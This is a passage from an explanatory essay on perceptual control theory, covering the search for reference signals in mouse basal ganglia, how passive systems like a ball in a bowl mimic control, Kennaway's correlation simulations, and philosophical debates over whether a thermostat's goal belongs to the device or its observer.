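### Looking for the reference value in the brain

All these experiments infer the reference value from behavior, so they can't confirm Powers's claim that it exists as a signal inside the animal. In the equation o = G(r − p), a constant r could be a signal from elsewhere in the nervous system or a fixed threshold in the cells that respond to p, and the animal would act the same way in either case. If r is zero, as Jones and colleagues assume for the bee, the equation becomes o = −Gp and needs no reference signal. A reference value that changes, as the rats' apparently did with the food, is more informative because something inside the animal must change with it.

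The neuroscientist Henry Yin and his group at Duke University have looked for such signals in the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain that help control movement. In a study published in 2015, Barter, Yin and colleagues filmed freely moving mice while recording from single cells in the substantia nigra pars reticulata, one of the regions through which the basal ganglia send signals to the rest of the brain. The firing rate of most cells rose or fell with the position of the mouse's head, either left to right or up and down. Barter and colleagues proposed that these signals set the reference values of position-control systems lower in the brain. Runkel described the same arrangement for the person moving the knot in a circle, where an upper loop adjusts the goal of a lower one.

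In a second study that year, the group found that neighboring dopamine-releasing cells fired in relation to the velocity or acceleration of movement. The group argued that dopamine adjusts the control of movement and rejected the view that these cells signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. That view still has broad support. Many neuroscientists also interpret the output of the basal ganglia differently, as a brake that the brain releases to allow a selected action.

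A correlation between a cell's firing and the position of the head can't identify a reference signal, although Willett and colleagues count this work among the evidence for perceptual control theory. When control is good, the perceptual signal p and the reference signal r are almost equal. With a loop gain of 99, p = 0.99r + 0.01d, where d is the disturbance. A cell whose firing follows head position could therefore be carrying either signal. Pushing the head would help to separate them, because a push too quick or too strong for the mouse to cancel would change the perceptual signal but not the reference signal.

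Stimulating the cells would be a more direct test. In a loop with a gain of 99, adding 5 units to the reference signal raises the controlled variable by 4.95. Adding 5 to the perceptual signal lowers it by 4.95, because the system corrects an error that isn't there. Adding 5 to the output raises it by only 0.05, because the loop cancels the addition like any other disturbance. If stimulating the cells moved the head to a new position, the experimenter would then have to push the head to check that the mouse resisted being moved from there. Barter and colleagues found that stimulating dopamine cells could make mice move. But movement alone doesn't show that the stimulation changed a goal, because a brief push on the head would also produce movement.

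## A ball in a bowl, which resists disturbance without a goal

If the mouse were controlling the position of its head, its head would resist a push, but a stiff neck would resist the push too. Many things resist disturbance without having a goal. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when pushed, a stretched spring returns to its original length, and a board nailed to the floor hardly moves. All three are in a passive equilibrium, which physical forces restore without a sensor, reference value or separate energy supply. An experimenter who measured only how far they moved could wrongly conclude that all three were controlling their position.

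### A spring with a gain of 99

The stability factor can't distinguish a spring from a controller. Suppose a weak spring joins a block on a slippery table to an experimenter's hand. When the hand slowly moves 10 centimeters, so does the block. The experimenter then adds a second spring, 99 times as stiff, between the block and a post. Now the same hand movement shifts the block by only 0.1 centimeters. The variance of the block's position falls to one ten-thousandth of what it was, so the stability factor is 0.9999, the same as for a controller with a loop gain of 99.

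The equations are the same too. Let d be the position of the hand and p the position of the block, both measured from where they started. Let o be the pull of the stiff spring, expressed as the distance it would drag the block against the weak one. The block comes to rest where the two pulls balance, which gives

p = o + d

o = 99(0 − p)

These are the loop equations with a reference value of zero and the ratio of the two stiffnesses in place of the gain. A nail is much stiffer than a spring, so a nailed-down board would have a higher stability factor than any of Powers's practiced subjects. The factor measures how firmly a variable is held in place, regardless of what holds it.

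### Kennaway's missing correlations

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, described a statistical difference between controllers and passive objects. Kennaway, a computer scientist, simulated an integrating controller, whose output keeps changing for as long as any error remains:

rate of change of o = k(r − p)

p = o + d

He set k to 100 per second, so the controller corrected a sudden disturbance in about a hundredth of a second. The reference value stayed at zero. The disturbance varied smoothly and randomly over about a second, and the run lasted 1,000 simulated seconds. The controlled variable fluctuated only 1/23 as much as the disturbance, which makes the stability factor about 0.998. The table gives the correlations he found and those for two other systems. For the ball, the output is the part of gravity that pulls it back down the slope.

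| System | Output and disturbance | Output and variable | Disturbance and variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennaway's integrating controller | −0.999 | 0.002 | 0.043 |
| Ball in a bowl, pushed slowly | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Proportional controller without noise | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In Kennaway's controller, the disturbance can affect the output only by changing the variable. Yet the disturbance and the output correlate almost perfectly, and neither correlates much with the variable that connects them. Powers had found the same pattern in people who tracked a bar on a screen.

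The near-zero correlation between output and variable follows from the equations. With r at zero, the variable is proportional to the output's rate of change. Over a long run, a quantity that stays within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes through each level about as often rising as falling. The variable therefore depends on how fast the disturbance is changing and hardly at all on its size. If the disturbance is rising by 5 units a second, the variable is 0.05, whether the disturbance is at −2 or 2.

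Kennaway treats correlations smaller than about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, since two unrelated signals that vary this slowly often correlate that much by chance. But the 0.043 correlation between disturbance and variable is probably not due to chance. If the output and the variable are uncorrelated, this correlation must equal the ratio of the standard deviations of the variable and the disturbance, which is 1/23.2, or 0.043. It results from imperfect control, and a higher gain would make it smaller.

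This pattern causes trouble for researchers who try to infer causes from observations alone. Their methods usually assume what they call faithfulness, which Kennaway sums up as "no causation without correlation". If one variable affects another, the two should be correlated unless several causal effects cancel exactly, which the methods treat as too unlikely to consider. A controller violates this assumption because its output cancels the disturbance's effect on the variable almost as soon as it appears. Someone who inferred causes from Kennaway's correlations would wrongly link the disturbance directly to the output and wrongly leave out the variable. Neither more data nor a different gain would help, as long as the controller still worked well.

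Although the output and the disturbance add up to the variable, a researcher who measures both can fail to reconstruct it if a small part of the disturbance is hidden. When Kennaway hid a tenth of the disturbance's variance, the sum of the output and the visible disturbance had a correlation of only 0.132 with the variable. The hidden part was small compared with the whole disturbance, but it was seven times as large as the variable's own fluctuations.

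### Why the pattern doesn't identify control

According to Kennaway, a ball in a bowl behaves quite differently from his integrating controller, because the ball's position and the slope's pull both follow the force of the push. The pattern in his controller comes from integration, though, and many controllers don't integrate, so correlations can't distinguish every controller from a passive object. A proportional controller, the kind in the basic loop equations, sets its output at G times the error. When r = 0, its variable is p = d/(1 + G), a scaled-down copy of the disturbance, and its correlations are the same as the ball's.

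Kennaway also simulated a controller with a proportional output and found that the output and the variable were uncorrelated. In that simulation the environment integrated the output, meaning that the output determined how fast the variable changed, as a tap determines how fast water rises in a bath. The Psychologist lists among the theory's predictions that a controlled input will have no reliable statistical relationship with the output. That prediction is too general, because without noise a proportional controller's input and output are perfectly correlated.

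Noise can also produce low correlations. If a proportional controller with a gain of 99 has a sensor whose random errors are a tenth the size of the disturbance, the correlation between disturbance and variable falls from 1 to 0.1, even though the loop contains no integrator.

Even the ball can reproduce Kennaway's figures if the experimenter chooses a different candidate variable. Suppose the bowl is full of thick oil and the experimenter records the ball's velocity instead of its position. The oil's drag is proportional to the velocity, and when the ball moves slowly, the drag equals the push plus the slope's pull. This is the integrating controller's equation p = o + d, where p is the drag, o is the slope's pull and d is the push. As the ball climbs, the slope's pull changes at a rate proportional to the velocity, which gives the controller's other equation. With a suitable bowl and oil,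 the correlations would match those in the first row of the table. Judged by these correlations, the ball would be controlling its velocity at zero. The correlations depend on what the experimenter measures as well as on the mechanism, so recognizing a controller requires looking at how it works.

### Energy, sensors and reference values

Kennaway's definition of a control system excludes the nail, because it requires the system to draw on an energy source to keep the variable at its reference value. It also excludes the ball, which rolls back using the energy someone supplied by pushing it up the side of the bowl. A driver who steers against the wind uses energy from food and fuel, which the wind did not supply.

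This criterion works for the ball, the spring, the nail and the driver, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives. A ping-pong ball floating in the upward stream of a hair dryer returns to its place after a nudge, and the dryer's motor supplies the energy, but nothing senses where the ball is. The criterion would also exclude some real control systems. *Large-Scale Self-Powered Vibration Control*, by Ligeikis, Hofmann and Scruggs, describes a controller that runs on energy harvested from the vibrations it is meant to reduce. A screw mechanism connects the vibrating structure to an electrical machine, and electronic circuits manage the flow of power to and from a storage capacitor.

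A sensor that the experimenter can block is a better sign of control, because a controller has separate parts for sensing and acting. Covering the knot with cardboard blocks the player's view but leaves the arm free to move. In the bowl, the slope serves as both sensor and actuator, so the experimenter can't remove one without the other. The vibration controller meets this criterion, but the floating ping-pong ball does not.

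The sensor may be hard to find. Kennaway points out that it is easy to demonstrate that mammals control their deep body temperature and harder to discover how they sense it. Passive and active correction can also occur together, as when someone bounces a ball on a racket to a steady height. Small errors correct themselves if the racket is already slowing on its upward stroke when it meets the ball, because a ball that has bounced too high comes down late, meets a slower racket and bounces lower the next time. *Actively tracking 'passive' stability in a ball bouncing task* (2003) describes this stability and explains that players also need some active control. If an experimenter nudged the ball slightly and saw the rhythm recover, the recovery might not depend on the player's sight at all. Repeating the nudge with the player blindfolded would show how much of the recovery depended on sight.

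A controller's reference value can also change while the rest of the system stays the same. When Powers asked his subjects to hold the bar at "some other position", they chose a new place and kept the bar there as steadily as before. Moving the post also gives the block on the table a new resting place, but the person who moves it has to supply the force that drags the block along. In a controller, a weak signal sets the new value and the system's own output supplies the force. A reference value that changes from within is therefore good evidence of control. This criterion correctly excludes the ball, the spring and the nail, but it also excludes controllers with a fixed, built-in reference value, so a constant value isn't evidence against control.

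### Several routes to the same end

In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers including Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to identify goals by how systems reach them. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe the two properties this tradition relies on. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find such a path from different starting points. A homing torpedo has both. It can find its way to a target from the south or the west, and if the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back toward the ship once they have gone.

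A ball in a bowl also has both properties. It reaches the bottom from any side, and it returns there after a push. Lee and McShea scored plasticity by how much longer a system's path becomes when it starts farther from the goal, with 1 as the score for a perfectly direct route. *E. coli* bacteria swimming toward a chemical attractant scored as high as 0.714, and a person feeling for a hidden heat source with one finger on a metal plate scored 0.176. A ball in a smooth bowl of thick oil would roll straight to the bottom and score 1. Lee and McShea say their measures alone cannot identify a goal-directed system, and they apply them only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

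Nagel tried to exclude the ball by also requiring, roughly, that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment does not fix the value of another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement "somewhat obscure". Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considered five interpretations of it and found a counterexample to each.

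| What the system must have | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables that affect it | A pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature passes |
| At least two independent restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| Restoring forces that work in coordination | The regulation of water in the blood fails, because kidneys and muscles each respond to the concentration separately |
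| Restoring forces that are independent of the disturbing forces | Nearly every working goal-directed system fails |
| The same independence, apart from the balance that the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl passes |

The requirement in the fourth row excludes working controllers because a controller makes its output mirror the disturbance, as the correlation of −0.999 in Kennaway's simulation shows. The last row was Nagel's reply to critics. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects the governor, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed, so the balance must come from how the machine is put together and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau answered that the same is true of the marble, because nothing balances the forces on it any longer if someone shatters the bowl.

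Bedau concluded that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value. But none of the five versions mentions a sensor. Requiring a sensor that an experimenter could block would exclude the marble and all the pendulums but keep the governor, whose arms sense the engine's speed. That would solve the problem of the ball, though it would not decide whether every device with a sensor has a goal in the full sense. In a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel left open whether the line between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis.

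Even when a system meets all these criteria, an experimenter can be wrong about which variable it controls. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Wright said that experiments with artificial light show that the plankton's goal is to keep the light around them constant, and that the benefit is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks escape from predators is a more likely benefit. On Wright's account, someone who measured only oxygen would find it steady and might name it as the controlled variable. But moving a lamp would disturb the light without disturbing the oxygen, and the plankton would move to restore the light.

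### Goals that the test misses

The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an organism differs from a ball because an internal program guides the organism's behavior. Nagel objected that nobody observes the program when judging that a process has a goal. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. The same distinction applies to the test, because a system can have a sensor, a reference value and its own energy supply and still fail to counteract a disturbance. Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, writes more generally that the choice of disturbances determines how much an experimenter can learn about a system.

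One mistake is to disturb the system too quickly. Suppose Kennaway's controller had a gain of 1 per second instead of 100, so that it needed about a second to correct an error. Its stability factor would be 0.99 against a disturbance that rises and falls once a minute, but 0.02 against one that rises and falls once a second. An experimenter using the faster one would probably conclude that nothing was controlling the variable. Powers avoided this by limiting his random disturbances to about one cycle every five seconds.

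Too strong a disturbance has a similar effect. If a controller with a gain of 99 can produce an output of at most 8 units, a disturbance of 5 moves the variable by 0.05, but a disturbance of 10 moves it by 2. Kennaway adds that this limits what researchers can learn by forcing a variable to a chosen value, their usual way of finding causes. A push strong enough to succeed puts the controller in a state it may never normally enter, while a weaker push only adds another disturbance for the controller to cancel.

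Weak control is easy to miss even when the disturbance is suitable. A loop with a gain of 0.1 removes only about a tenth of each disturbance and has a stability factor of 0.17. The signs of a goal were also faint in Lee and McShea's bacteria, whose persistence scores were mostly around 0.04, where 0 means random movement. At any moment, a bacterium was only slightly more likely than chance to be moving toward the attractant, so an observer would need many tracks to notice the bias.

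Conflict can hide control from the test. When two players try to hold the knot over different dots, each cancels the other's pull. Suppose the dots are four inches apart, the rubber bands are unbreakable, and each player can pull hard enough to move the knot six inches but no more. If each player has a gain of 99, both will pull as hard as they can, and the knot will sit midway between the dots. If a third person then pushes the knot an inch toward one dot, neither player can pull harder and neither has reason to pull less, so the knot moves the full inch. Someone applying the test would conclude that nobody was controlling the knot, although both players were trying to. The third person would have to push the knot almost two inches, close to one of the dots, before meeting any resistance.

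Other goals end when the system reaches them. On Mayr's account, goal-directed processes stop at their endpoint, as a salmon's journey does when it arrives at the stream where it hatched. A salmon moved after it arrives might no longer correct its position, so the experimenter has to intervene during the journey, for instance by moving the fish sideways and checking whether it changes course to compensate. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require a goal-directed system to start an action in relation to a goal, adjust it when something interferes, and end it in a way that makes sense, whether by succeeding, persisting or giving up. The test checks the adjustment, so an experimenter has to observe the start and the end separately.

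Goals that nothing can satisfy are the hardest to test. Lee and McShea recount an objection to feedback theories of purpose by the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who pointed out that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, though an object that doesn't exist can't send signals to guide the search. A perceptual control theorist can answer that the goal is a reference value inside the searcher, which can specify a perception that never occurs. But an experimenter can't move the Grail to see whether the searcher follows it, and can test only the smaller goals along the way. For example, the experimenter could close the road to the next chapel on the searcher's list and see whether he finds another way there.

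## A thermostat, and whether its goal belongs to it or to its observer

Unlike a ball in a bowl, a thermostat has a sensor, an adjustable setting and a furnace with its own fuel. An experimenter can also open the case and see how it works. But even among people who agree on how it works, some think the goal is in the device, and others think an owner or observer attributes the goal to it.

### A lamp beside the sensor

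An owner sets a thermostat to 20 degrees Celsius, and the furnace keeps the room at 20 whatever the weather. Someone then puts a lamp next to the thermostat. The lamp hardly warms the room, but it makes the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the air around it. The furnace burns less, and the room cools to 15, which brings the sensor back to 20.

The table compares the lamp with two other disturbances, assuming the thermostat keeps its sensor at exactly 20 degrees. The furnace's heat is the number of degrees by which it warms the room above the outside air. At the start, the outside air is at 10 degrees and the room and the sensor are both at 20, so the furnace's heat is 10. The first number in each cell is the value the variable would have taken if the furnace's heat had stayed at 10, and the second is the value it takes with the thermostat working.

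| Disturbance | Furnace's heat | Room | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pressure falls by a fifth | 8 → 10 | 18 → 20 | 18 → 20 |
| Outside air cools to 0 | 10 → 20 | 10 → 20 | 10 → 20 |
| Lamp warms the sensor by 5 | 10 → 5 | 20 → 15 | 25 → 20 |

Suppose three experimenters respectively propose the furnace's heat, the room's temperature and the sensor's temperature as the controlled variable. If they only lower the gas pressure, all three variables pass the test, because the furnace runs longer and each returns to its starting value. Cold weather rules out the furnace's heat, which doubles when it should have stayed at 10. The lamp rules out the room's temperature, which should have stayed at 20 but falls to 15 because the thermostat cuts the heat. Only the sensor's temperature ends at 20 in all three tests.

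The owner wants a warm room, and an observer who has seen the thermostat only in ordinary weather says that it controls the room's temperature, but it actually controls the temperature of its sensor. The two temperatures match as long as nothing heats or cools the sensor separately, which is why installers keep thermostats away from lamps and radiators. In *Texts in Cybernetic Theory* (1988), a conference workbook from the American Society for Cybernetics, Powers located the thermostat's purpose in "the steady temperature of the room where the sensor is located". If a lamp heats the sensor, the thermostat keeps the temperature steady only at the sensor, not in the rest of the room.

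If the owner had turned the dial down to 15, the room would also have cooled to 15. Someone with only a room thermometer couldn't tell the two cases apart. A thermometer on the sensor would show the difference, because turning the dial takes the sensor down to 15 and the lamp leaves it at 20. Cooling the sensor has the opposite effect to the lamp, so a tenant whose landlord has locked the dial can get more heat by laying a cold, wet cloth over the sensor. The landlord and the tenant then have different goals for the room, while the thermostat keeps its sensor at the landlord's setting.

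Two controllers that seem to do the same job can also control different variables. Powers described a factory engineer who turns a valve to keep a steam gauge at 327 pounds per square inch, until an automatic controller replaces him. The controller takes its signal from the pressure sensor, not the dial. If somebody bent the gauge's needle to read 10 pounds too high, the engineer would keep the needle at 327 and the pressure at 317, while the automatic controller would keep the pressure at 327.

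### What "objective" could mean

People who call the result of the test objective may mean that different investigators would reach the same result, that the result doesn't depend on the investigator's choices, or that it names a real part of the system. A result can be objective in one sense and not in another. For example, everyone agrees on when midnight falls, although that depends on a choice people made about time zones. The position of a hoop's center of gravity doesn't depend on anyone's choice, but the center lies in the empty middle and isn't part of the hoop.

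The three experimenters with the thermostat started from different candidates and came to agree because the disturbances ruled out all but one. But agreement alone proves little. If none of them had thought of the lamp, two candidates would have survived, and they might have wrongly agreed on the room's temperature. Researchers studying fly balls disagreed because the flights they first studied could not distinguish between their candidates.

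Agreement also depends on whether the investigators can perceive the variable. Powers wrote that people can discover what another organism controls, even something highly abstract, if they learn to apply the same or equivalent stages of perception to what they sense. An experimenter who didn't know what a right angle was could never find the pattern in Powers's coin game, and someone studying a fish that controls an electric field needs an instrument that measures it. There is little direct evidence on how often independent investigators reach the same answer. In most of the demonstrations, one experimenter tests each subject. A better trial would give the same unknown system to several people, each working alone, and compare their answers.

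### The exchange of 1943 to 1950

The modern argument about purpose in machines began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The aim of making purpose a subject for science goes back at least to 1917, when the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry set out, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, to study it "as an objective phenomenon".

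Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed studying any object from the outside, by relating its output to its input and ignoring its internal structure. They called behavior active if the object supplies the energy for its own output, and passive otherwise. Active behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself. A clock is not, because it runs toward no final condition, and neither is a gun, because it can fire at random. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved "teleological" for purposeful behavior guided by negative feedback, which means that it depends on how far the object still is from its goal.

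They foresaw the complaint that "may be interpreted" is vague, and replied that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact". Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose of drinking, and the muscles follow without separate commands. This reply fits poorly with their method, because a physiological fact lies inside the body and their method leaves out what is inside. Even their strict definition of teleological behavior depends on an interpreter, because it measures error from "the final state interpreted as the purpose".

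The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay in *Philosophy of Science* (1950), which printed his comments, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder in one issue. Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990) reviewed the exchange from a cybernetician's standpoint in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*. In his account, the quarrel arose from the claim that purpose was superfluous because ordinary causes could explain everything in the examples. Taylor's counterexample on feedback was a compass needle, which swings back to north when turned aside and so might seem to have a goal under the definition.

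Rosenblueth and Wiener answered that the needle's behavior is passive, but they conceded that it seemed "desirable to regard" its motion as purposeful, with its resting position as the goal. This concession conflicts with their original classification, in which only active behavior could be purposeful. And if a goal is whatever an observer finds it desirable to regard as one, then it belongs to the observer.

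They could have given a better answer by pointing to the internal reference value, which von Glasersfeld says Taylor overlooked. In a feedback device, the same effect does not always lead to the same action. At 18 degrees, a thermostat turns the furnace on if its dial is set to 20 and leaves it off if the dial is set to 16. The needle has nothing corresponding to the dial, and the magnetic field alone determines where it comes to rest.

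Taylor's charge that purpose is superfluous is harder to dismiss, because a thermostat runs entirely on ordinary causes. Rosenblueth and colleagues accepted this and held that purpose, as they defined it, is compatible with determinism. A full account of why the furnace came on last night would cover the cold wind and the closing of a switch. But someone who knows the controlled variable, that the device keeps its sensor at 20 degrees, can also predict how it will respond to an open window or a room full of guests before either happens.

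### The case for a goal inside the device

Rosenblueth and colleagues placed the goal outside the machine. Their phrase "signals from the goal" suits a torpedo tracking a ship but not a thermostat, because 20 degrees is not an object that could send a signal. Powers placed the goal inside the machine, as a reference signal. In his steam example, the controller represents each 10 pounds of pressure by one volt, and its goal is a steady 32.7 volts on one wire.

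The strongest support for the realist view is that the reference value can be checked inside the device. An experimenter can estimate it from outside, then open the case and read the reference voltage. If the two disagree, the experimenter was wrong about the device, whatever anyone wanted to think. The reference signal also differs physically from a disturbance. Powers described a power-driven gun mount whose barrel feels as if it were set in concrete to anyone who pushes it, but the operator can swing it around by turning a knob between two fingers.

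The realist's evidence is weaker for living things. Brain recordings have not yet separated a reference signal from a perceptual one, so the idea that a goal is a signal inside the organism remains a hypothesis that accounts for behavior. Powers and colleagues presented it as a hypothesis, comparing the model's hidden parts to the electron, which physicists accept without seeing it because predictions based on it succeed.

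### Who sets the dial

One objection is that the goal of 20 degrees belongs to the owner, who chose it. Von Glasersfeld accepts a version of this. He thinks it legitimate to speak of a purpose in a refrigerator or a guided missile, but says the user sets its goal, whereas a prisoner planning an escape builds his own goal from memories of life outside. He also borrows the British cybernetician Gordon Pask's distinction between a purpose *for* a system and a purpose *in* it. Pask held that any system with a purpose for it also has a purpose in it. The lamp example shows that the two can differ. The purpose for the thermostat is a warm room, while the purpose in it, as Powers uses the word, is a sensor at 20 degrees.

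*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to achieve them, though the two can overlap. It defines a goal as a desired state of the world. On that definition, the owner has the goal and the thermostat is only a means. The lamp would then cause a failure of sensing, and the owner would lose control of the room even though the device works perfectly.

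Powers's theory makes the contrast between machine and organism less sharp than it looks. He estimated that the human body has 600 to 800 small control systems that each regulate the strain in one tendon. They all receive their reference signals from higher in the nervous system, so each loop's reference comes from outside it, as a thermostat's dial setting does. A person doesn't choose the references at the other end of the chain either. Powers thought that the body must come with some built-in ones, such as a level of blood sugar, and "for lack of a better idea" he attributed them to DNA.

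Who sets the reference value therefore makes no difference to what the test reveals about the device. It does matter to what the device's goal is for, which an experimenter can investigate with the same test. Suppose the owner feels cold in the lamp-lit room and turns the dial up to 25. The sensor settles at 25 and the room returns to 20. If the experimenter then gives her a thick sweater, she may turn the dial down again. If she does this consistently, her feeling of warmth is the controlled variable of a larger loop, and the thermostat's reference value is one of the outputs she varies to control it. The thermostat serves her goal much as the tendon loops in her arm do.

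A programmable thermostat is a slightly harder case, because it changes its own setting. Powers mentions one that goes from 68 degrees Fahrenheit by day to 62 at night. The program that makes this change is inside the thermostat, but it doesn't depend on anything the thermostat senses about the room or the people in it. It stays the same until the owner rewrites it, however warm or cold she is.

### The observer who draws the boundary

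The answer depends on whether the system includes the owner. Second-order cybernetics takes up this issue by studying the observer along with the system that the observer describes. Von Glasersfeld belonged to this movement and founded radical constructivism, which holds that people build their knowledge to organize their experience and cannot use it to discover a reality independent of them. He was not opposed to Powers. *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality* (Richards and von Glasersfeld, 1979) had developed a constructivist theory of knowledge from Powers's 1973 book, and Powers and von Glasersfeld both presented their work at the 1988 conference.

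The goal can be said to depend on the observer because nothing in the device marks where the system ends. An observer who counts only the thermostat and furnace as the system finds that it controls the sensor's temperature, while one who includes the owner finds that it controls her warmth. When she turns the dial, she changes a reference value in the first description, but her action is an ordinary output in the second. The thermostat has no information that could settle which description is right, since a nearby lamp and a warm day have the same effect on its sensor. Von Glasersfeld argues similarly in *Cybernetics, Experience, and the Concept of Self* that an organism can learn to eliminate its errors without knowing anything of an outside world, and that it is an observer who relates its output to an environment.

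All of this is true, but it shows only that the observer chooses which question to ask. The two descriptions are compatible, since both imply that the room drops to 15 when the lamp goes on and returns to 20 after the owner turns the dial to 25. Someone weighing a suitcase likewise decides whether to empty it first, but doesn't choose what it weighs full or empty. Many boundaries also yield no controlled variable. For example, nothing inside a line drawn around the curtains and the window keeps any quantity steady against disturbances.

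A more radical version of the argument would call the room the controller and the thermostat its environment, since the furnace warms the room and the room's temperature switches the furnace. Powers answered that each affects the other but only the thermostat controls. A faint signal in the thermostat releases a large amount of heat, whereas the path from the furnace back to the sensor amplifies nothing. In the table above, the furnace's heat ranged from 5 to 20 while the sensor stayed at 20, and that difference remains wherever one draws the boundary between system and environment.

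A controlled variable need not depend on the observer, even though the observer computes it. Marken notes that a controlled variable is typically a function of several physical variables. Romeo controls his distance from Juliet, which is a function of their positions. If a mapmaker moves the zero point of the grid ten miles east, both lovers' coordinates change but the distance between them stays the same.

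### Goals as patterns that predict

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between these two. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes a strategy for predicting behavior in which an observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, if the strategy works reliably, the thing has those goals, and no further fact inside it could make the description false. He did not think this made goals a matter of taste, and he liked to compare them to centers of gravity. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern can exist whether or not anyone notices it, and that an observer who misses it will predict worse or with much more labor.

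This view has the advantage of explaining how people can be right about the goals of a dog or a chess program while knowing almost nothing about how it works inside. It also lets people attribute goals before neuroscientists have found a reference signal.

Dennett's approach gives the same answer as the test for the thermostat. "It keeps the room at 20 degrees" predicts the thermostat's behavior well on most days but fails when a lamp warms the sensor, while "it keeps its sensor at 20 degrees" predicts well in both cases. The test can even help apply Dennett's approach, since an observer using it looks for conditions in which two rival descriptions lead to different predictions.

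Dennett also discussed thermostats. He argued that a simple one has so few connections with the room that the same control box could do a very different job, and that adding more kinds of sensor would tie it more closely to the room. The lamp example supports this. If the thermostat averaged two sensors, with the lamp beside one of them, the room would settle at 17.5 instead of 15. With ten sensors it would settle at 19.5. The lamp would not affect a device that used the middle reading of many sensors. The owner's description becomes more accurate as the device gets better at sensing what the owner cares about.

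Dennett's and Powers's views differ on a heater that measures the outside air temperature, not the room's, and supplies the amount of heat that a formula prescribes. In changing weather it keeps the room at 20 degrees as well as a thermostat does. An observer using Dennett's strategy could reasonably treat it as aiming at 20 degrees until someone opens a window and the heater doesn't compensate. The observer would then say that the description worked over a limited range. On Powers's account, the heater was never controlling the room's temperature, because that temperature was not part of a feedback loop. He also argued that such pure compensation fails in most real settings, since a system would have to sense every disturbance and correctly account for its effect. Powers's account does better here because it lets us predict which disturbances the heater will fail to correct.

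Dennett's view does better with two thermostats that act identically under every disturbance. One compares its sensor reading with a signal whose adjustable setting somebody has glued in place, and the other switches at a threshold fixed by the shape of a metal strip. The test cannot tell them apart, and for Dennett their goals do not differ. A realist who insists that the goal is a separate signal must open them up and then explain why the same steady temperature is a goal in one and not in the other. It seems more reasonable to say that both have a reference value and that only one represents it by a signal.

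### One variable or a family of them

Anything that keeps the area of a rectangle constant also keeps the square root of the area constant. No disturbance can change one without changing the other, so the test can't distinguish them. The same is true of the logarithm of the area and of any other quantity that has a different value for each area.

The stability factor can't show whether a person is controlling a rectangle's area or the square root of that area. Suppose the rectangle's height takes the values 5, 10 and 20. With a fixed width of 10, its area would be 50, 100 and 200. A person controlling the area keeps it at 99, 100 and 101. The stability factor is 0.99983 for the area and 0.99980 for its square root, and the difference comes only from the way the square root compresses large numbers. An observer following Marken's advice to prefer the formula with the highest stability factor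 would pick the area here, even if the person's brain were working with the square root.

The size of the errors might better show whether a person controls a rectangle's area or the square root of its area. Removing 10 units of area from a rectangle of 100 lowers the square root by 0.51, but removing 10 from a rectangle of 400 lowers it by only 0.25. Someone whose nervous system compares square roots would therefore correct the same loss of area about half as strongly in the larger rectangle. An experimenter could look for this difference in the small errors that remain. But someone who controlled area with a lower gain for big rectangles would make the same errors. The same problem arose in deciding whether people control distance or angle in tracking.

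Every quantity in such a family divides the possible states in the same way, into those the system accepts and those it corrects. Choosing among them is like choosing between 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, or between 327 pounds and 32.7 volts. The choice changes the words and numbers in the report but not the predictions about what the system will correct. The same was true of the players who gave different names to one coin pattern. So the test's predictions can be independent of the observer's choices while the test still leaves open which quantity the system represents inside. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants the test to name a real part of the system, and only an investigation of the system's insides can close it.

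Some quantities that appear equivalent to the controlled variable are not, and changing the reference value reveals the difference. A person who keeps a rectangle's area at 100 also keeps *width minus 100 divided by height* at zero. If an experimenter asks the person to double the area, the widths at heights of 5, 10 and 20 become 40, 20 and 10. The area stays at 200, but the other quantity is now 20, 10 and 5. The experimenter could not have told the two apart by testing at only one size.

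### What Powers conceded

If people know only their own perceptual signals, as Powers's theory holds, then an experimenter who disturbs a variable and watches it stay still is also watching her own perceptions. Powers fully accepted this. In *Experience, Reality, and HPCT* (1994–95), a collection of his e-mail posts, he told a correspondent in April 1995 to assume "that I am NEVER talking about real reality the way it really is". By "physical variables" he meant the variables in physicists' models. In a late essay, *Radical Constructivism and PCT* (posted online in 2023), he wrote that the relation of perceptions to things in the outside world "is probably not knowable".

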